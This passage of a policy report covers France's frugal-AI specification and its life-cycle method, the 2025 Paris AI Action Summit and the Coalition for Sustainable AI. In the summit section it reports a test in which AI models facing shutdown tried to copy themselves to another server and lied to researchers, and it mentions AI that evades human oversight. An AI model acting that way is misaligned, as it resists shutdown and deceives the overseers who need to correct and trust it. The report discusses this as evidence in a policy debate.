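Planetary limits are thresholds for nine environmental processes, including climate change, biodiversity loss and freshwater use. Scientists proposed them in 2009 to define a safe space for humanity. They are hard to apply to a single piece of software because there is no agreed rule for how much of the world's carbon or water a council's mail room may use, and the working group does not suggest one. It also acknowledges that its method can compare two systems but cannot give an absolute verdict. A project team could therefore show that one option consumes less than another without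 knowing whether either fits within the limits. Since the definition only requires uses to *aim* to stay within them, this part of it can guide discussion but cannot determine whether a service passes or fails.

### How the method works

The method is a life-cycle analysis of an AI service over one year. Analysts first define how much service they are measuring. For an AI system, this is a year of availability with *x* requests, and the impact is:

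*ax* + *b* + *cy*

Here *a* is the impact of one request, *b* the impact of the original training and other fixed costs, *c* the impact of one retraining, and *y* the number of retrainings in the year. The largest term may be *ax* for a popular model and *b* for one that few people use. To assess a complete service, analysts add the impact of whatever else is needed to use it, such as a web server, the network and users' devices.

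They then list the equipment in three groups (users' devices, networks and data centres) and cover each item's whole life cycle. They also cover the AI system from the decision to build it, through design, testing, deployment and operation, to its retirement. The working group insists on including every training run, even failed ones, and the collection and preparation of data. A company that published only the electricity used in its final, successful run would leave out much of this.

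Most equipment also does other work, so analysts have to assign part of its impact to the service. In one of the group's examples, somebody uses a computer seven hours a day for five years, or 12,775 hours. If an AI service takes up a fifth of the machine for 500 of those hours, that equals 100 hours of full use, and the service bears about 0.8 per cent of the impact of making the computer. The group prefers measured electricity use to the manufacturer's maximum ratings. Analysts multiply the servers' consumption by a factor that covers cooling and the data centre's other overheads.

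The group prefers emissions figures based on where the machines run over figures based on the supplier's electricity contract, so a company can't lower its result just by buying green certificates. The choice of country can matter more than any improvement to the software. In *Comment évaluer les impacts écologiques d'un projet en IA ?* (2024), Anne-Laure Ligozat, a computer scientist who also contributed to the specification, compared 101 grams of CO2 equivalent per kilowatt-hour in France with 927 grams in Poland.

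The working group ranks its indicators by priority:

| Priority | Indicators |
|---|---|
| High | Climate change; depletion of minerals and metals; primary energy; electricity |
| Medium | Water; acidification; fine particles; ionising radiation |
| Low | Toxicity to humans; toxicity to freshwater life |

The order mostly reflects which data are publicly available, not which harms are worst. Water is in the middle category even though it causes some of the sharpest local concern about data centres. The working group added water to an existing list because recent studies had found that AI might use a lot of it. The specification distinguishes withdrawal, where the water may return to a river after use, from consumption, where it doesn't. At a minimum, analysts should estimate the water that the data centre uses on site and the water that power stations consume to generate its electricity.

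The effects described so far are first-order effects, which come directly from the equipment. Second-order effects come from using the service, such as the fuel saved by driver-assistance software. Higher-order effects come from wider changes in how people live and consume. Rebound effects can be second-order or higher-order. Analysts compare a scenario with the AI service to a credible scenario without it. They may not compare driver-assistance software to a 1980s car, for example, because an average new car already has some driver assistance. They list the likely good and bad effects and any measures to prevent the bad ones. Carbon offsets do not count as preventive measures.

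Ligozat gives an example in which these effects oppose each other. An AI system that smooths road traffic saves fuel at first. But because journeys are quicker, some people move further from work, towns spread and total driving increases. The system also prolongs reliance on cars, when the alternative might have been better public transport. An analyst who measured only the servers and the first month's fuel savings would conclude that the project was good for the climate.

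The group took most of the method from existing documents, which makes the results easier to compare with those for other digital services:

- ISO 14040, the international standard for life-cycle analysis, and L.1410, an application of it to digital technology by the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency;
- ADEME's rules of 2021 for assessing digital services, which supply most of the indicators and the way of sharing out equipment;
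- the ITU's L.1480, on indirect effects;
- ISO/IEC 22989 and 5338, on the vocabulary and life cycle of AI.

The group took only the most flexible level of L.1480, a descriptive list, because the fuller methods are complex and little known. An assessment therefore quantifies direct effects but may describe rebound only in words. The group names access to suppliers' data as the biggest obstacle. Analysts need data on private models, cloud computing and processor manufacturing. Without it, they must use estimates and declare the uncertainty. Mistral AI, which had its own data, later used the method in a study of one of its models.

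### An invented example: sorting letters at a town hall

All the figures in this example are invented. A town hall receives 200,000 letters and emails a year and wants to send each one to the right department. It could use simple rules that look for words such as "school" or "parking", train a small classifier (a model that only sorts text into categories), or pay for access to a general language model. When a letter goes to the wrong department, a clerk spends one minute at a 30-watt computer redirecting it.

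The table covers only electricity. A full assessment would also include manufacturing, water and the other indicators.

| | Simple rules | Small classifier | General language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity per letter | 0.001 Wh | 0.01 Wh | 2 Wh |
| All letters (*ax*) | 0.2 kWh | 2 kWh | 400 kWh |
| Development or share of training (*b*) | 1 kWh | 20 kWh | 100 kWh |
| Retraining (*cy*) | 0 | 2 × 5 = 10 kWh | 0 |
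| Letters sent to the wrong department | 40,000 | 14,000 | 8,000 |
| Clerks' computers | 20 kWh | 7 kWh | 4 kWh |
| Total | 21.2 kWh | 39 kWh | 504 kWh |

The rules use the least electricity. If the objective is only that every letter eventually reaches the right desk, the town hall can't show that it needs AI, because clerks can correct the rules' mistakes. But the rules require 433 more hours of clerical work a year than the classifier, which uses only about 18 kWh more. The town hall could reasonably make saving this time part of its objective, and there would then be a good case for the classifier. The language model is much harder to justify, since it uses 13 times as much electricity as the classifier to save another 100 hours.

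The result depends on how the town hall defines its objective, and the method can't determine that objective. Even the language model would use only about as much electricity in a year as a French household uses in six weeks, so one town hall's decision hardly matters, though the same decision across thousands of organisations might.

Suppose the town hall picks the language model anyway, and the supplier halves the electricity per request from 2 Wh to 1 Wh. The price falls, and the town hall starts using the model to summarise each letter and draft a reply, which triples its requests to 600,000. Running the model now takes 600 kWh instead of 400. The town hall's share of the training would also grow, because the method divides it by number of requests.

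This is a direct rebound, and it cancels the whole saving once use more than doubles. If the town hall instead bought new tablets with the money it saved, the rebound would be indirect, and an assessment of letter sorting could easily miss it.

### The good practices

Contributors' favourite practice was to consider alternatives to AI. The working group advises teams to describe their need without naming a solution, and to justify each performance requirement. If a buyer insists on 95 per cent accuracy, for instance, the team should ask how staff will handle the other 5 per cent, and why they couldn't handle every case that way. It should also ask whether people can wait for the system's results, because a system that runs overnight may need fewer machines.

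Another practice is to build frugality into the management of every project, for example by setting a carbon budget that the project may not exceed. The group also suggests that an organisation could retire an existing application of similar impact each time it starts a new one. This suggestion comes closest to limiting total use and would directly address the rebound effect, but it is optional.

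The group advises organisations to use the equipment they already own. Making a machine can have as much environmental impact as running it for several years, so the group suggests sharing machines between teams and spreading long calculations over nights and weekends to delay buying a more powerful one.

Two practices concern training. Teams should set criteria for retraining a model, such as a significant change in its input data, and avoid retraining too often. Before a large training run, they can train on a small sample, measure the consumption and extrapolate. The group warns that this works less well when the data vary widely.

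Teams can also split a large model into several small ones, with a light model for the obvious cases and a heavier one for the rest. The group states that a general model has a larger footprint than the specialised models combined. This is plausible for a town hall that only sorts letters, but less convincing for an organisation with hundreds of different tasks, which would have to train and maintain a model for each.

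The group admits that the evidence for all these practices is weak, because it had no measurements of how much each one saves. Contributors instead voted on the likely gain and effort, and more than half of the voters came from companies and AI suppliers. They expected some of the largest gains from training staff, considering alternatives and making frugality part of each project. The practices they rated easiest included reusing trained models, compressing data and limiting retraining. An organisation that started with these could become more efficient without becoming frugal, because none of them requires it to question its need for AI. The group also says that its selection did not take rebound effects into account.

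### What the drafters discussed

Ligozat says the group discussed whom the specification was for and how frugality differed from efficiency. She does not say who took which side, but the specification shows how the group settled both questions.

The group wrote the specification for producers, suppliers, customers and public buyers, and for campaigners who want to check a company's claims. It left out social and ethical questions, and took no position on how useful AI is in fields such as health or security. This narrow scope probably made it easier for companies, researchers and campaigners to agree. It also weakened the definition, because an organisation has to question whether it needs AI but decides the answer itself.

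On the second subject, the advocates of a strong definition did well. The group defined an "efficient system" and a "frugal service" separately, and kept the need for AI as a condition of the latter. Many companies would have preferred to call any well-optimised model frugal. Ligozat's own advice to researchers, a flow chart she drew up with the AI researcher Sasha Luccioni in 2021, also starts with need. Its first question is whether they really need AI, and if they don't, they go no further.

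The rules for advertising are also strict. A supplier that wants to call a service frugal must publish figures for the high-priority indicators, describe the good practices it has adopted, and list the likely indirect harms. To claim that the service does more good than harm in an environmental category, it must also set out the gains and losses side by side. It may not count carbon offsets, purchases of renewable electricity or the reuse of waste heat, so heating nearby homes, as the Jean Zay supercomputer does, would not count. But suppliers apply these rules themselves. They must state whether an outsider has reviewed the assessment, but such a review is not required.

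### From the specification to public purchasing

Ecolab and its partners have since turned the specification into shorter, more practical documents. Ecolab's *Référentiel général pour l'IA frugale*, a brief summary, sets out six steps for a project, starting with making sure the need exists. In June 2025, Ecolab released the *Engagement Kit for Frugal Artificial Intelligence Within Your Organisation*, produced with AFNOR and the association Hub France IA. It contains 15 voluntary commitments, most of which are assigned to a specific type of employee. For example, a project's steering committee should define the need precisely, and the designer of an organisation's AI portal should show users the energy use or carbon emissions of their requests.

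The kit is easier to follow than a 100-page specification, and organisations can adapt it for their own AI charters. It is also less strict. Ecolab still wants organisations to question the need for AI before any deployment, but the kit's training commitment includes making staff aware of AI's opportunities so they can find relevant uses.

Public purchasing offers more leverage. In November 2025 the state's digital and purchasing directorates and the ecology ministry issued a guide for buyers, *Fiche pratique pour l'Achat Responsable de solutions d'Intelligence Artificielle (IA)* (2025). It comes from MiNumEco, a joint team of the digital directorate and the ministry that works on greener public computing. The guide refers buyers to the specification and the kit. Under the guide, project teams should check that they need AI, weigh its benefits against its impacts and consider rebound effects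 before they buy.

The guide also suggests contract terms that would require a supplier to disclose how many times it trains and retrains the model, and to measure the impact on climate, water and energy. The supplier could not make the algorithm more complex without telling the buyer, who could keep the earlier version. This last term is useful because suppliers often replace models with larger ones, and a buyer who chose a small model could otherwise end up paying for and powering much more than it needs.

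Unlike the guide, the law behind it is binding. The Climate and Resilience law of August 2021 gave public buyers until August 2026 to include at least one environmental consideration and one environmental criterion in every contract, according to the *Guide Pas-à-Pas* from CGDD, the ministry department that includes Ecolab. *Pour des achats de prestations intellectuelles éco-responsables*, a tool sheet for buyers of professional services, traces the deadline to article 35 of the law.

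The law does not require buyers to use the specification or to ask whether they need AI. MiNumEco passes on a recommendation that the environment should count for at least 10 per cent of the marks. At 10 per cent, a bidder that earns three of the ten environmental points still beats one that earns nine if it scores seven points more on price and quality. Buyers have also usually decided to have an AI system before they mark bids for one.

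The specification also contributed to European standards work. In June 2024 a joint committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC approved preliminary work on guidelines and metrics for AI's environmental impact, which Ecolab presents as the next stage of its own effort. CEN and CENELEC published a technical report on environmentally sustainable AI in 2025. European technical reports provide information and set no requirements, so companies in France and other countries don't have to follow it.

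Official documents that recommend the specification are easier to find than organisations that have applied it. Apart from Mistral, one example is a non-profit that runs an open data platform. It reports in Vume AI's *AFNOR's Frugal AI Best Practices Dataset* that it has adopted all 31 practices, but this is only its own account. Neither the kit nor the purchasing guide gives the number of services that meet the definition of frugality or the number of projects that dropped AI after an assessment. The second number would be the better measure of success, but it is hard to collect because organisations rarely announce decisions not to buy software.

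### Can it make anyone forgo AI?

An obvious objection to the specification is that it cannot make anyone forgo AI. Its measurement of AI's footprint also has limits. The method covers equipment and direct effects thoroughly, but it depends on data that suppliers often keep private, and it may describe rebound effects without measuring them.

The second half is correct. No authority checks whether an organisation really needed AI, and a manager who wants a chatbot can write a justification for one. Contributors themselves reported that it was difficult to get senior managers involved and that short-term financial goals took priority over environmental ones.

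While calling for frugality, the state also encourages the use of AI. In his foreword to DINUM's *Guide d'usage de l'IA pour les agents publics de l'État* (2026), written for civil servants, the minister David Amiel says that those who know how to use AI will have a considerable advantage in their work. The ecology ministry's *Feuille de route Numérique et Intelligence Artificielle* (2025) tasks Ecolab with strengthening the use of AI for the ecological transition. This is compatible with frugality, which allows AI where it is worth the resources it uses, but it means Ecolab is responsible for both questioning AI projects and promoting them.

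Much use of AI never reaches a project committee. Three state inspectorates (IGF, IGAS and IGA, 2026) found that public bodies were trying out AI without national coordination or any real pooling of resources. They cite a September 2025 survey by a union of local-authority chief executives, in which 40 per cent of local-authority staff used AI tools secretly. Managers cannot question whether AI is needed for uses they do not know about, and employees who use free chatbots bypass the purchasing process, where the state has most influence.

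A voluntary document can still change decisions in undecided organisations. It gives an engineer who doubts a project an official reason to ask for a comparison with simpler software. Teams that follow it also record the conditions under which a service is worthwhile, and consider shutting it down if those conditions no longer hold. A compulsory test of need would go further, but the state would then have to rule on which uses of AI are justified, a political judgement that the working group declined to make.

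### Nothing on dangerous behaviour

The specification does not cover dangerous behaviour by AI models, such as deceiving their operators, helping someone make a weapon or escaping human control. For security, the working group refers readers to the competent authorities, which did not yet include Inesia, and a footnote links to the national cybersecurity agency's April 2024 recommendations on securing generative AI systems.

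In the good practices, the group does describe security as a possible obstacle to frugality, noting that firewalls, encryption and intrusion detection systems may require extra equipment. Testing a model for dangerous abilities or monitoring it in use may also require extra equipment. Both take computing power, which the method would count as an environmental impact, but it would not count a catastrophe they might prevent. This hardly matters for a letter-sorting classifier, but it would be a serious gap if anyone used the method alone to choose between advanced general models.

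The group set out to write about environmental impact, so the omission does not show that the environment had displaced other risks. The purchasing guide of November 2025 is better evidence, because MiNumEco included a list of AI's effects on society. The list covers false information, discrimination, cyberattacks, job losses, copyright and dependence on foreign technology, but not the possible loss of human control over an AI system.

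## The Paris AI Action Summit of February 2025

France held the third international summit on AI at the Grand Palais in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, following the first at Bletchley Park in Britain and the second in Seoul in May 2024. France named it the AI Action Summit, a change from the British government's title, the AI Safety Summit. France and India co-chaired the event, and participants came from about 100 countries.

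The organisers arranged the work under five themes: AI in the public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. Safety came under trust, and the agenda did not mention the possibility that an AI system could escape human control. The organisers gave the environment a separate forum rather than a theme, and prepared an international coalition on the subject. According to *France's AI Action Summit*, a briefing by the American think tank CSIS, "action" in the summit's new name meant the adoption of AI, and Macron wanted to convey optimism.

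### Anne Bouverot's reasons

In early 2024, as Anne Bouverot was finishing the AI Commission's report, Macron asked her to organise the summit. She gave her reasons at a hearing of the National Assembly's foreign affairs committee on 5 February 2025 (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 31*, 2025).

Bouverot told the deputies that she had tried to make AI more concrete, with examples from health, industry, the climate and education. She also spoke of a clear economic objective, to put France and Europe on the world map of AI. She repeated this objective when a deputy asked what result she hoped for.

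In her evidence, she described AI's energy consumption as a major issue and said the summit would be the first to discuss AI and energy together in an international setting. But she also presented France's surplus of low-carbon electricity as an asset for attracting data centres. To connect these two points, she proposed a "third way", distinct from the American and Chinese ones, in which France and Europe would favour small, open models built for specific uses. These models need less computing power, though she added that France still had to increase its capacity.

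Several deputies from the left and the right pressed her on energy. Dominique Voynet, a Green and former environment minister, pointed out that Google's emissions had risen by 48 per cent in five years. Guillaume Bigot of the far-right Rassemblement National complained that the programme largely neglected the subject. Other deputies asked about jobs, weapons, discrimination and foreign interference, but no deputy asked about losing control of AI. Only Julien Nocetti, a foreign ministry adviser speaking in a personal capacity, mentioned existential risk, when he divided the debate into techno-optimists and alarmists.

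In interviews, Bouverot explained more directly why safety had become a smaller part of the programme. She said that the Bletchley Park summit had taken place during "a bit of a science fiction moment" and that the world had since moved on to tangible effects. She told AFP, in an interview carried by The News International, that the organisers didn't want to talk only about risks. She also said there was currently no evidence of a risk that AI would escape human control, and that she wanted to work from whatever level of scientific consensus existed.

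Scientific consensus is a reasonable basis for a summit of 100 countries, but "no evidence" was too strong by the time of the summit. In December 2024 Apollo Research, a British group that tests AI models, put several in a fictional scenario in which they faced being shut down. Some tried to copy themselves to another server, and some lied when the researchers asked why. The test showed that a model could try to escape, which is some evidence of the risk even if experts disagree about how much. It did not show that a model could really escape, because the researchers had designed the scenario to provoke such behaviour.

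### The two days

Bouverot opened the summit on 10 February by warning that, although AI could help fight climate change, "its current trajectory is unsustainable". Milmo (2025), in *'Engine of inequality'*, led his Guardian account with this warning and noted that the organisers had played down safety on the agenda.

Another of her opening remarks became better known among AI safety researchers. Xinhua's *AI action summit opens in Paris* (2025) quotes her as saying it was high time to "move from science fiction to the real world of application of AI". *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, treated the remark as a dismissal of existential risk. So did *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI.

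The words Xinhua quoted do not mention existential risk. They could mean that people should look at what AI already does, which is how Bouverot had used the phrase a few days earlier in the summit's *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit*, where she wrote about demystifying a complicated technology. But the critics had good grounds for their interpretation. RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, an article by Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet of the French group SaferAI, reports that Bouverot had used the same phrase to describe the mood at Bletchley Park and that banners in the main hall read "AI Science, not Science Fiction".

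The slogan was unfortunate, because scientists had just finished the most thorough review of the subject. In January, about 100 of them, led by Yoshua Bengio, had published the International AI Safety Report with the support of 30 countries, including France. According to Wildeford's *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit*, the report concluded that progress could be anything from slow to extremely rapid, that there was evidence of emerging risks such as hacking, biological attacks and AI that evades human oversight, and that methods for managing these risks were still immature. The organisers put the report in a side event, held in what Transformer and RUSI both describe as a back room.

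Companies' safety plans received even less attention. In Seoul, 16 companies, including Mistral AI, had promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks in time for the Paris summit. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in the days around the opening. But Campos and Touzet point out that the programme had no session on whether the companies had kept their promise, and presentations of the frameworks took place in hotels around the city.

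People still discussed safety in Paris that week. *Paris AI Summit summary*, a set of slides by the New Zealand computer scientist Knott, covers a separate conference where speakers discussed regulating artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that equals or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks. The Future of Life Institute backed a new platform for mapping major AI risks. But heads of state and company directors were mostly in the main hall, where Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, said the biggest risk could be missing out, according to Axios' *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit* (2025).

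The official programme covered the environment. The Coalition for Sustainable AI's *Forum Sustainable AI Agenda* lists speakers from Nvidia, Google and the International Energy Agency (IEA), along with the French environment minister and Anne-Laure Ligozat, who had contributed to the AFNOR specification. Myers West (2025), co-director of the AI Now Institute, an American think tank that opposes the industry's current direction, gave the main speech.

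Energy also came up in the leaders' session. Fatih Birol, head of the IEA, told about 300 leaders that the AI revolution depended on better coordination over energy. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, said that power-hungry AI systems were "already placing an unsustainable strain on our planet", in remarks reported by the UN Environment Programme (UNEP). Birol was asking how to supply enough electricity for AI, while Guterres wanted AI to use less of it.

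### "Plug, baby, plug"

Macron closed the first day with the speech *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle*. In it, Macron (2025) announced €109 billion of private investment in French AI by French and foreign companies, much of it for data centres. This was about four times the total in the AI Commission's five-year plan.

The €109 billion total consists of pledges, and the companies involved could still delay or cancel projects. Macron said the money would come in "the years to come" but gave no end date. He compared the total with recent American announcements, the largest of which was Stargate, a plan by OpenAI and its partners to invest $500 billion over four years. Relative to national income, the French total was roughly twice as large as Stargate, since the American economy is about nine times the size of the French one.

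Macron's main argument for building in France was its electricity. He said that nuclear power supplied more than 75 per cent of it (the share that year was closer to two-thirds) and that France had exported 90 terawatt-hours in 2024. Alluding to Donald Trump, he said that "a good friend" across the ocean liked to say "drill, baby, drill", but that France had no need to drill and could offer "plug, baby, plug". The government had already identified 35 sites for data centres. Macron promised to apply the method France had used to rebuild Notre-Dame cathedral, with a firm deadline, simpler procedures and one person in charge.

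In this evening speech, Macron promised to speed up AI, whose trajectory Bouverot had called unsustainable that morning. He mentioned the environment only as an advantage, saying that French electricity was low in carbon and available. He did not mention AI's total consumption, water, materials, any limit on growth or catastrophic risk. He promised to protect copyright, children and human creativity, and left regulation for the next day's discussion with other leaders.

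### What the leaders signed

The Paris declaration is titled *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet*. The copy published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) lists 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission as signatories, and Climate Action later counted 61 countries. The declaration did not bind its signatories. A week before the summit, in the Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025), officials asked member states to approve the text as an "NBI", or non-binding instrument.

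The leaders set out six priorities. One was "making AI sustainable for people and the planet", and under it they reported that they had:

- shared knowledge to encourage investment in sustainable hardware, infrastructure and models;
- promoted an international discussion on AI and the environment;
- welcomed an IEA observatory of AI's impact on energy;
- showcased energy-friendly innovations.

The statement contains much less about the environment than its title suggests. It does not include the words "climate", "carbon", "emissions" or "water", and it sets no reduction targets.

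The summit's statement discusses safety, but vaguely. Another of its six priorities calls for AI that is "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy". In a later paragraph, the leaders agreed that benefiting from AI depends on "Trust and Safety", praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits and noted the companies' voluntary commitments. They promised to keep working on transparency and on one specific risk, the threat to reliable information. They did not mention biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control, although many of the same governments, including France and China, had warned at Bletchley Park of catastrophic harm.

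The sustainability passage is therefore longer and names one new institution, the observatory. This gives sustainability more emphasis, but neither passage would make a company or a government change its plans.

### Why the United States and Britain refused

The British government said the statement did not provide enough practical clarity on global governance or address harder questions about national security, according to Transformer. The Wire adds that the prime minister's office could not agree to all of it. Campos and Touzet took the refusal as a sign that Britain might defend the legacy of Bletchley Park.

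But national security is narrower than that legacy. Days after the summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime. Some of these could be catastrophic, but the government did not cite human extinction as a reason for refusing to sign.

Vice-President JD Vance's speech is the best guide to the American position. According to Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, he said he had not come to talk about AI safety and that the future of AI would not be won by "handwringing about safety". He also said he liked the summit's "deregulatory flavor". Britain found the statement too weak on security, but the American objection was not that it contained too little about risk.

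France had hoped to hold a middle position between the great powers. China signed the summit declaration, but the United States did not. Most of the leading AI companies are American, so any agreement on either AI's environmental footprint or catastrophic risk would have needed American support to have much effect.

### The Coalition for Sustainable AI

France launched the Coalition for Sustainable AI with UNEP and the International Telecommunication Union at the summit. According to Japeto's *Paris AI Action Summit*, the coalition started with more than 100 partners, including 11 countries, 37 technology companies and five international organisations.

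Companies, associations and research institutes can join as members, and governments and international organisations as supporters. They all endorse a "shared vision", which the Coalition for Sustainable AI set out in its founding document. It asks for:

- common methods for measuring AI's environmental impact, especially its energy consumption;
- life-cycle analysis of both hardware and software;
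- ways for companies to report the impact of their products;
- research on algorithms that need less computing power and data;
- more use of AI to protect the environment.

Much of this resembles the AFNOR specification, but the coalition does not require its members to question whether they need AI. It warns in a single sentence that AI's footprint could exceed planetary limits and could "pose a limit to the deployment of AI at scale". A company can therefore sign because it wants to protect the climate or because it wants enough electricity to build more data centres.

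The founding document of the Coalition for Sustainable AI states explicitly that the coalition is not binding. *2026 New comers*, a presentation for recent recruits, adds that the coalition is not a legal entity and that neither members nor supporters make any financial commitment. The coalition lists projects in an online "Initiatives Hub", but members do not have to endorse or pay for them. No member has promised to reduce its consumption, so the coalition cannot expel a company whose consumption keeps rising.

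These arrangements made it easy to join. By spring 2026 the coalition had about 220 members and 23 supporting countries and international organisations. It had also helped to produce or publicise a fair amount of work:

- a position paper on technical challenges and a plan for common standards, drawn up with international standards bodies;
- the IEA's observatory, which began publishing data on AI and energy in April 2025;
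- a hub with 25 projects to reduce AI's footprint and 41 that use AI to help the environment;
- a group of more than 30 organisations working on AI and the protection of oceans and coasts;
- a continuing project led by the company Resilio to assess generative AI with up to 16 environmental indicators, due by the Swiss AI summit of 2027.

The Coalition for Sustainable AI had also planned a guide to public purchasing for the second half of 2026. In November, its home page listed recent events that included research presentations, side events at UN meetings and a networking breakfast with Mistral AI.

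In December 2025 the UN Environment Assembly, which represents all UN member states, adopted a resolution on the environmental sustainability of AI systems. Kenya, a founding member of the Coalition for Sustainable AI, had proposed it, and the coalition calls it the first multilateral resolution on the subject. Kenya and the other governments deserve the credit for negotiating it, but the coalition gave them an existing group of allies.

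The Frugal AI Challenge, which Hugging Face's *Announcing the winners of the Frugal AI Challenge* describes, was the first summit deliverable to test models. Teams had to detect climate misinformation in text, wildfire risk in images or illegal logging in sound recordings, and the judges scored both accuracy and energy use. One winner detected misinformation using a small language model with a light classifier on top. The contest showed that small models can do well on narrow tasks, as Bouverot had argued.

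### From Paris to New Delhi

India hosted the next summit, the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi in February 2026. More than 90 countries and international organisations endorsed its declaration, according to CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration*. The declaration covered the environment under "Resilience, Innovation, and Efficiency", one of its seven headings.

In the text published by India's Ministry of External Affairs, the signatories recognised AI's growing demands on energy, infrastructure and natural resources. They supported energy-efficient systems and added that affordable AI could widen access and speed up local innovation. They also welcomed voluntary principles that encourage governments to use public purchasing to spread efficient equipment and models.

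This emphasis differed from that of the Paris summit. In a country where many people have little access to AI, a cheaper model that uses less electricity is useful mainly because more people can use it. Wider access is a good aim, but it risks a rebound effect, in which increased use offsets some or all of the electricity saved.

Bouverot told the New Delhi summit about a new Resilient AI Challenge, according to Digital Watch's *Building Trusted AI at Scale*. The Coalition for Sustainable AI's *TERMS RESILIENT AI CHALLENGE* lists the French and Indian governments and UNESCO as its organisers, with help from Mistral AI, Hugging Face and others. Competitors had to compress existing models to use less energy while staying accurate.

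Google and Mistral AI supported this approach. At a session covered in Digital Watch's *Smaller Footprint Bigger Impact Building Sustainable AI for the Future*, James Manyika of Google and Arthur Mensch of Mistral said that limited energy supplies made efficiency a commercial necessity. They were probably right. In that case, companies would pursue efficiency without the coalition, but they lack a reason to limit use.

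The French consultancy Wavestone (2026) won the text category in July. It said its team had achieved 45 per cent "resource optimisation" on a large language model without worsening its performance. If that means 45 per cent less energy per request, an 82 per cent rise in use would cancel the saving.

The coalition has therefore done best at the useful work of bringing people together and spreading measurement methods. Its presentation for new members gives the number of members, events and projects, but no figure for energy saved.

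### What safety advocates lost

The computer scientist Stuart Russell, quoted in Transformer, called the statement's failure to address catastrophic risk "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude". Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called the summit a missed opportunity. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, compared the mood to a film in which politicians refuse to believe in an approaching comet, and told the Guardian that "asteroid denial is back in full swing".

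One can accept the complaint about the summit without accepting these predictions of disaster. Governments had commissioned a scientific report on advanced AI, and companies had promised them safety plans by a set date. Paris was the obvious place to discuss both. Climate ministers meet every year, and labour ministers have a UN agency, but no other meeting brought American and Chinese officials together with the heads of the main AI companies to discuss losing control of their systems. France could have added jobs and energy to the agenda without moving the report to a side room.

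Bengio accepted the wider agenda and said that the organisers cared about spreading AI's benefits. But he argued that a loss of control over AI could be severe enough to call for the precautionary principle, under which governments act against a grave danger before scientists are certain of it. France wrote this principle into its constitution in 2005 for damage to the environment. French officials did not explain why it should not also apply to AI, whose developers warned of extinction.

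The loss was smaller than some advocates suggested. The Seoul commitments were voluntary, and a session in Paris could not have forced companies to keep them. France had also created its evaluation institute, Inesia, ten days before the summit. But the programme supports the main complaint, because the organisers deliberately kept catastrophic risk out of the main sessions, a choice Bouverot had already explained.

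### What the defenders gained

In *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance* (2025), Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, was delighted with the same decision. He argues that fears of extinction are speculative and have always distracted governments from real dangers. He thinks politicians adopted the vague term "AI safety" because they were embarrassed by these fears but afraid to dismiss them. In his view, the summit let them concentrate on risks that experts can test for, such as AI that helps amateurs make biological weapons, spreads disinformation or carries out cyberattacks.

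There was also a democratic case for a wider agenda. Cambodia, Senegal and Uruguay signed the Paris statement but had not been at Bletchley Park. Governments worried about access to AI, jobs or electricity have a right to raise those concerns at a meeting on global governance. The economist Daron Acemoglu, who attended, found it "a breath of fresh air" to talk about what society wants from AI while Silicon Valley and Washington were calling for acceleration (Acemoglu, 2025).

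This is a good defence of a summit on present and testable risks, but it fits the Paris summit less well. The leaders promised to address only one of the three risks on MacCarthy's list, disinformation, and RUSI's commentator found that discussion of current harms was muted too. A biological weapon made with AI could kill millions of people, so MacCarthy is also defending part of the catastrophic-risk agenda that the organisers left out.

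The wider agenda allowed more countries to take part and gave time to workers' representatives, who warned that AI could increase inequality. But DFRLab's *AI Summit emphasizes innovation and competition over trust and safety* (2025), an analysis from a research group at the Atlantic Council, concluded that competition and economic growth had become the focus. France cut the time spent on extinction risk, but not all of that time went to more immediate dangers.

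### What environmental critics saw

Environmental groups welcomed the summit to some extent. Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *AI Action Summit in Paris*, were pleased that sustainable AI had reached international politics. They run AlgorithmWatch, a group in Berlin and Zurich that examines the effects of automated systems. They also praised Current AI, a foundation for AI in the public interest that France announced at the summit, with a planned €2.5 billion over five years.

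They objected that France used sustainability to support expansion. They thought many of the announcements conveyed the same message, that Europe needs bigger models and more infrastructure, and that nobody needs to worry about the environmental cost because nuclear power is clean. They called the Coalition for Sustainable AI "window-dressing" and refused to join until it showed results.

Macron's speech supports their first point. He used low-carbon power to justify faster construction and did not ask what the new data centres were for. If a company is going to build a data centre somewhere, France is a better place for it than a country that burns coal. But French electricity exports already replace some gas and coal power in neighbouring countries. If data centres in France use that electricity instead, those countries may have to burn more fuel, and the emissions will not appear in the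 French figures.

Calling the coalition "window-dressing" is a little harsh, because common measurements are useful and governments need them before they can regulate. But the critics were right that it would have no power to restrain its members, and nothing in its first two years gave them reason to change their minds.

Funding is the clearest evidence of France's priorities. The €109 billion for investment was more than 40 times the planned budget of Current AI, which was itself meant to develop AI. The environmental coalition required no money from anyone, and the organisers announced no comparable funding for research on controlling advanced systems. Environmental concerns received more official time than catastrophic risk, with a forum, a coalition and a place in the statement's title. But France could have done more about either concern without doing less about the other, whereas doing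 more about either would have hindered the investment plan.

Before the summit, more than 100 civil society organisations had asked governments to phase out fossil fuels, make supply chains responsible and "bring computing within limits", according to Homo Digitalis' *We sign a common CSO statement for the AI Summit*. Neither the leaders' statement nor the coalition's shared vision includes a limit on computing.

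## Measuring the footprint: the Mistral study and official estimates

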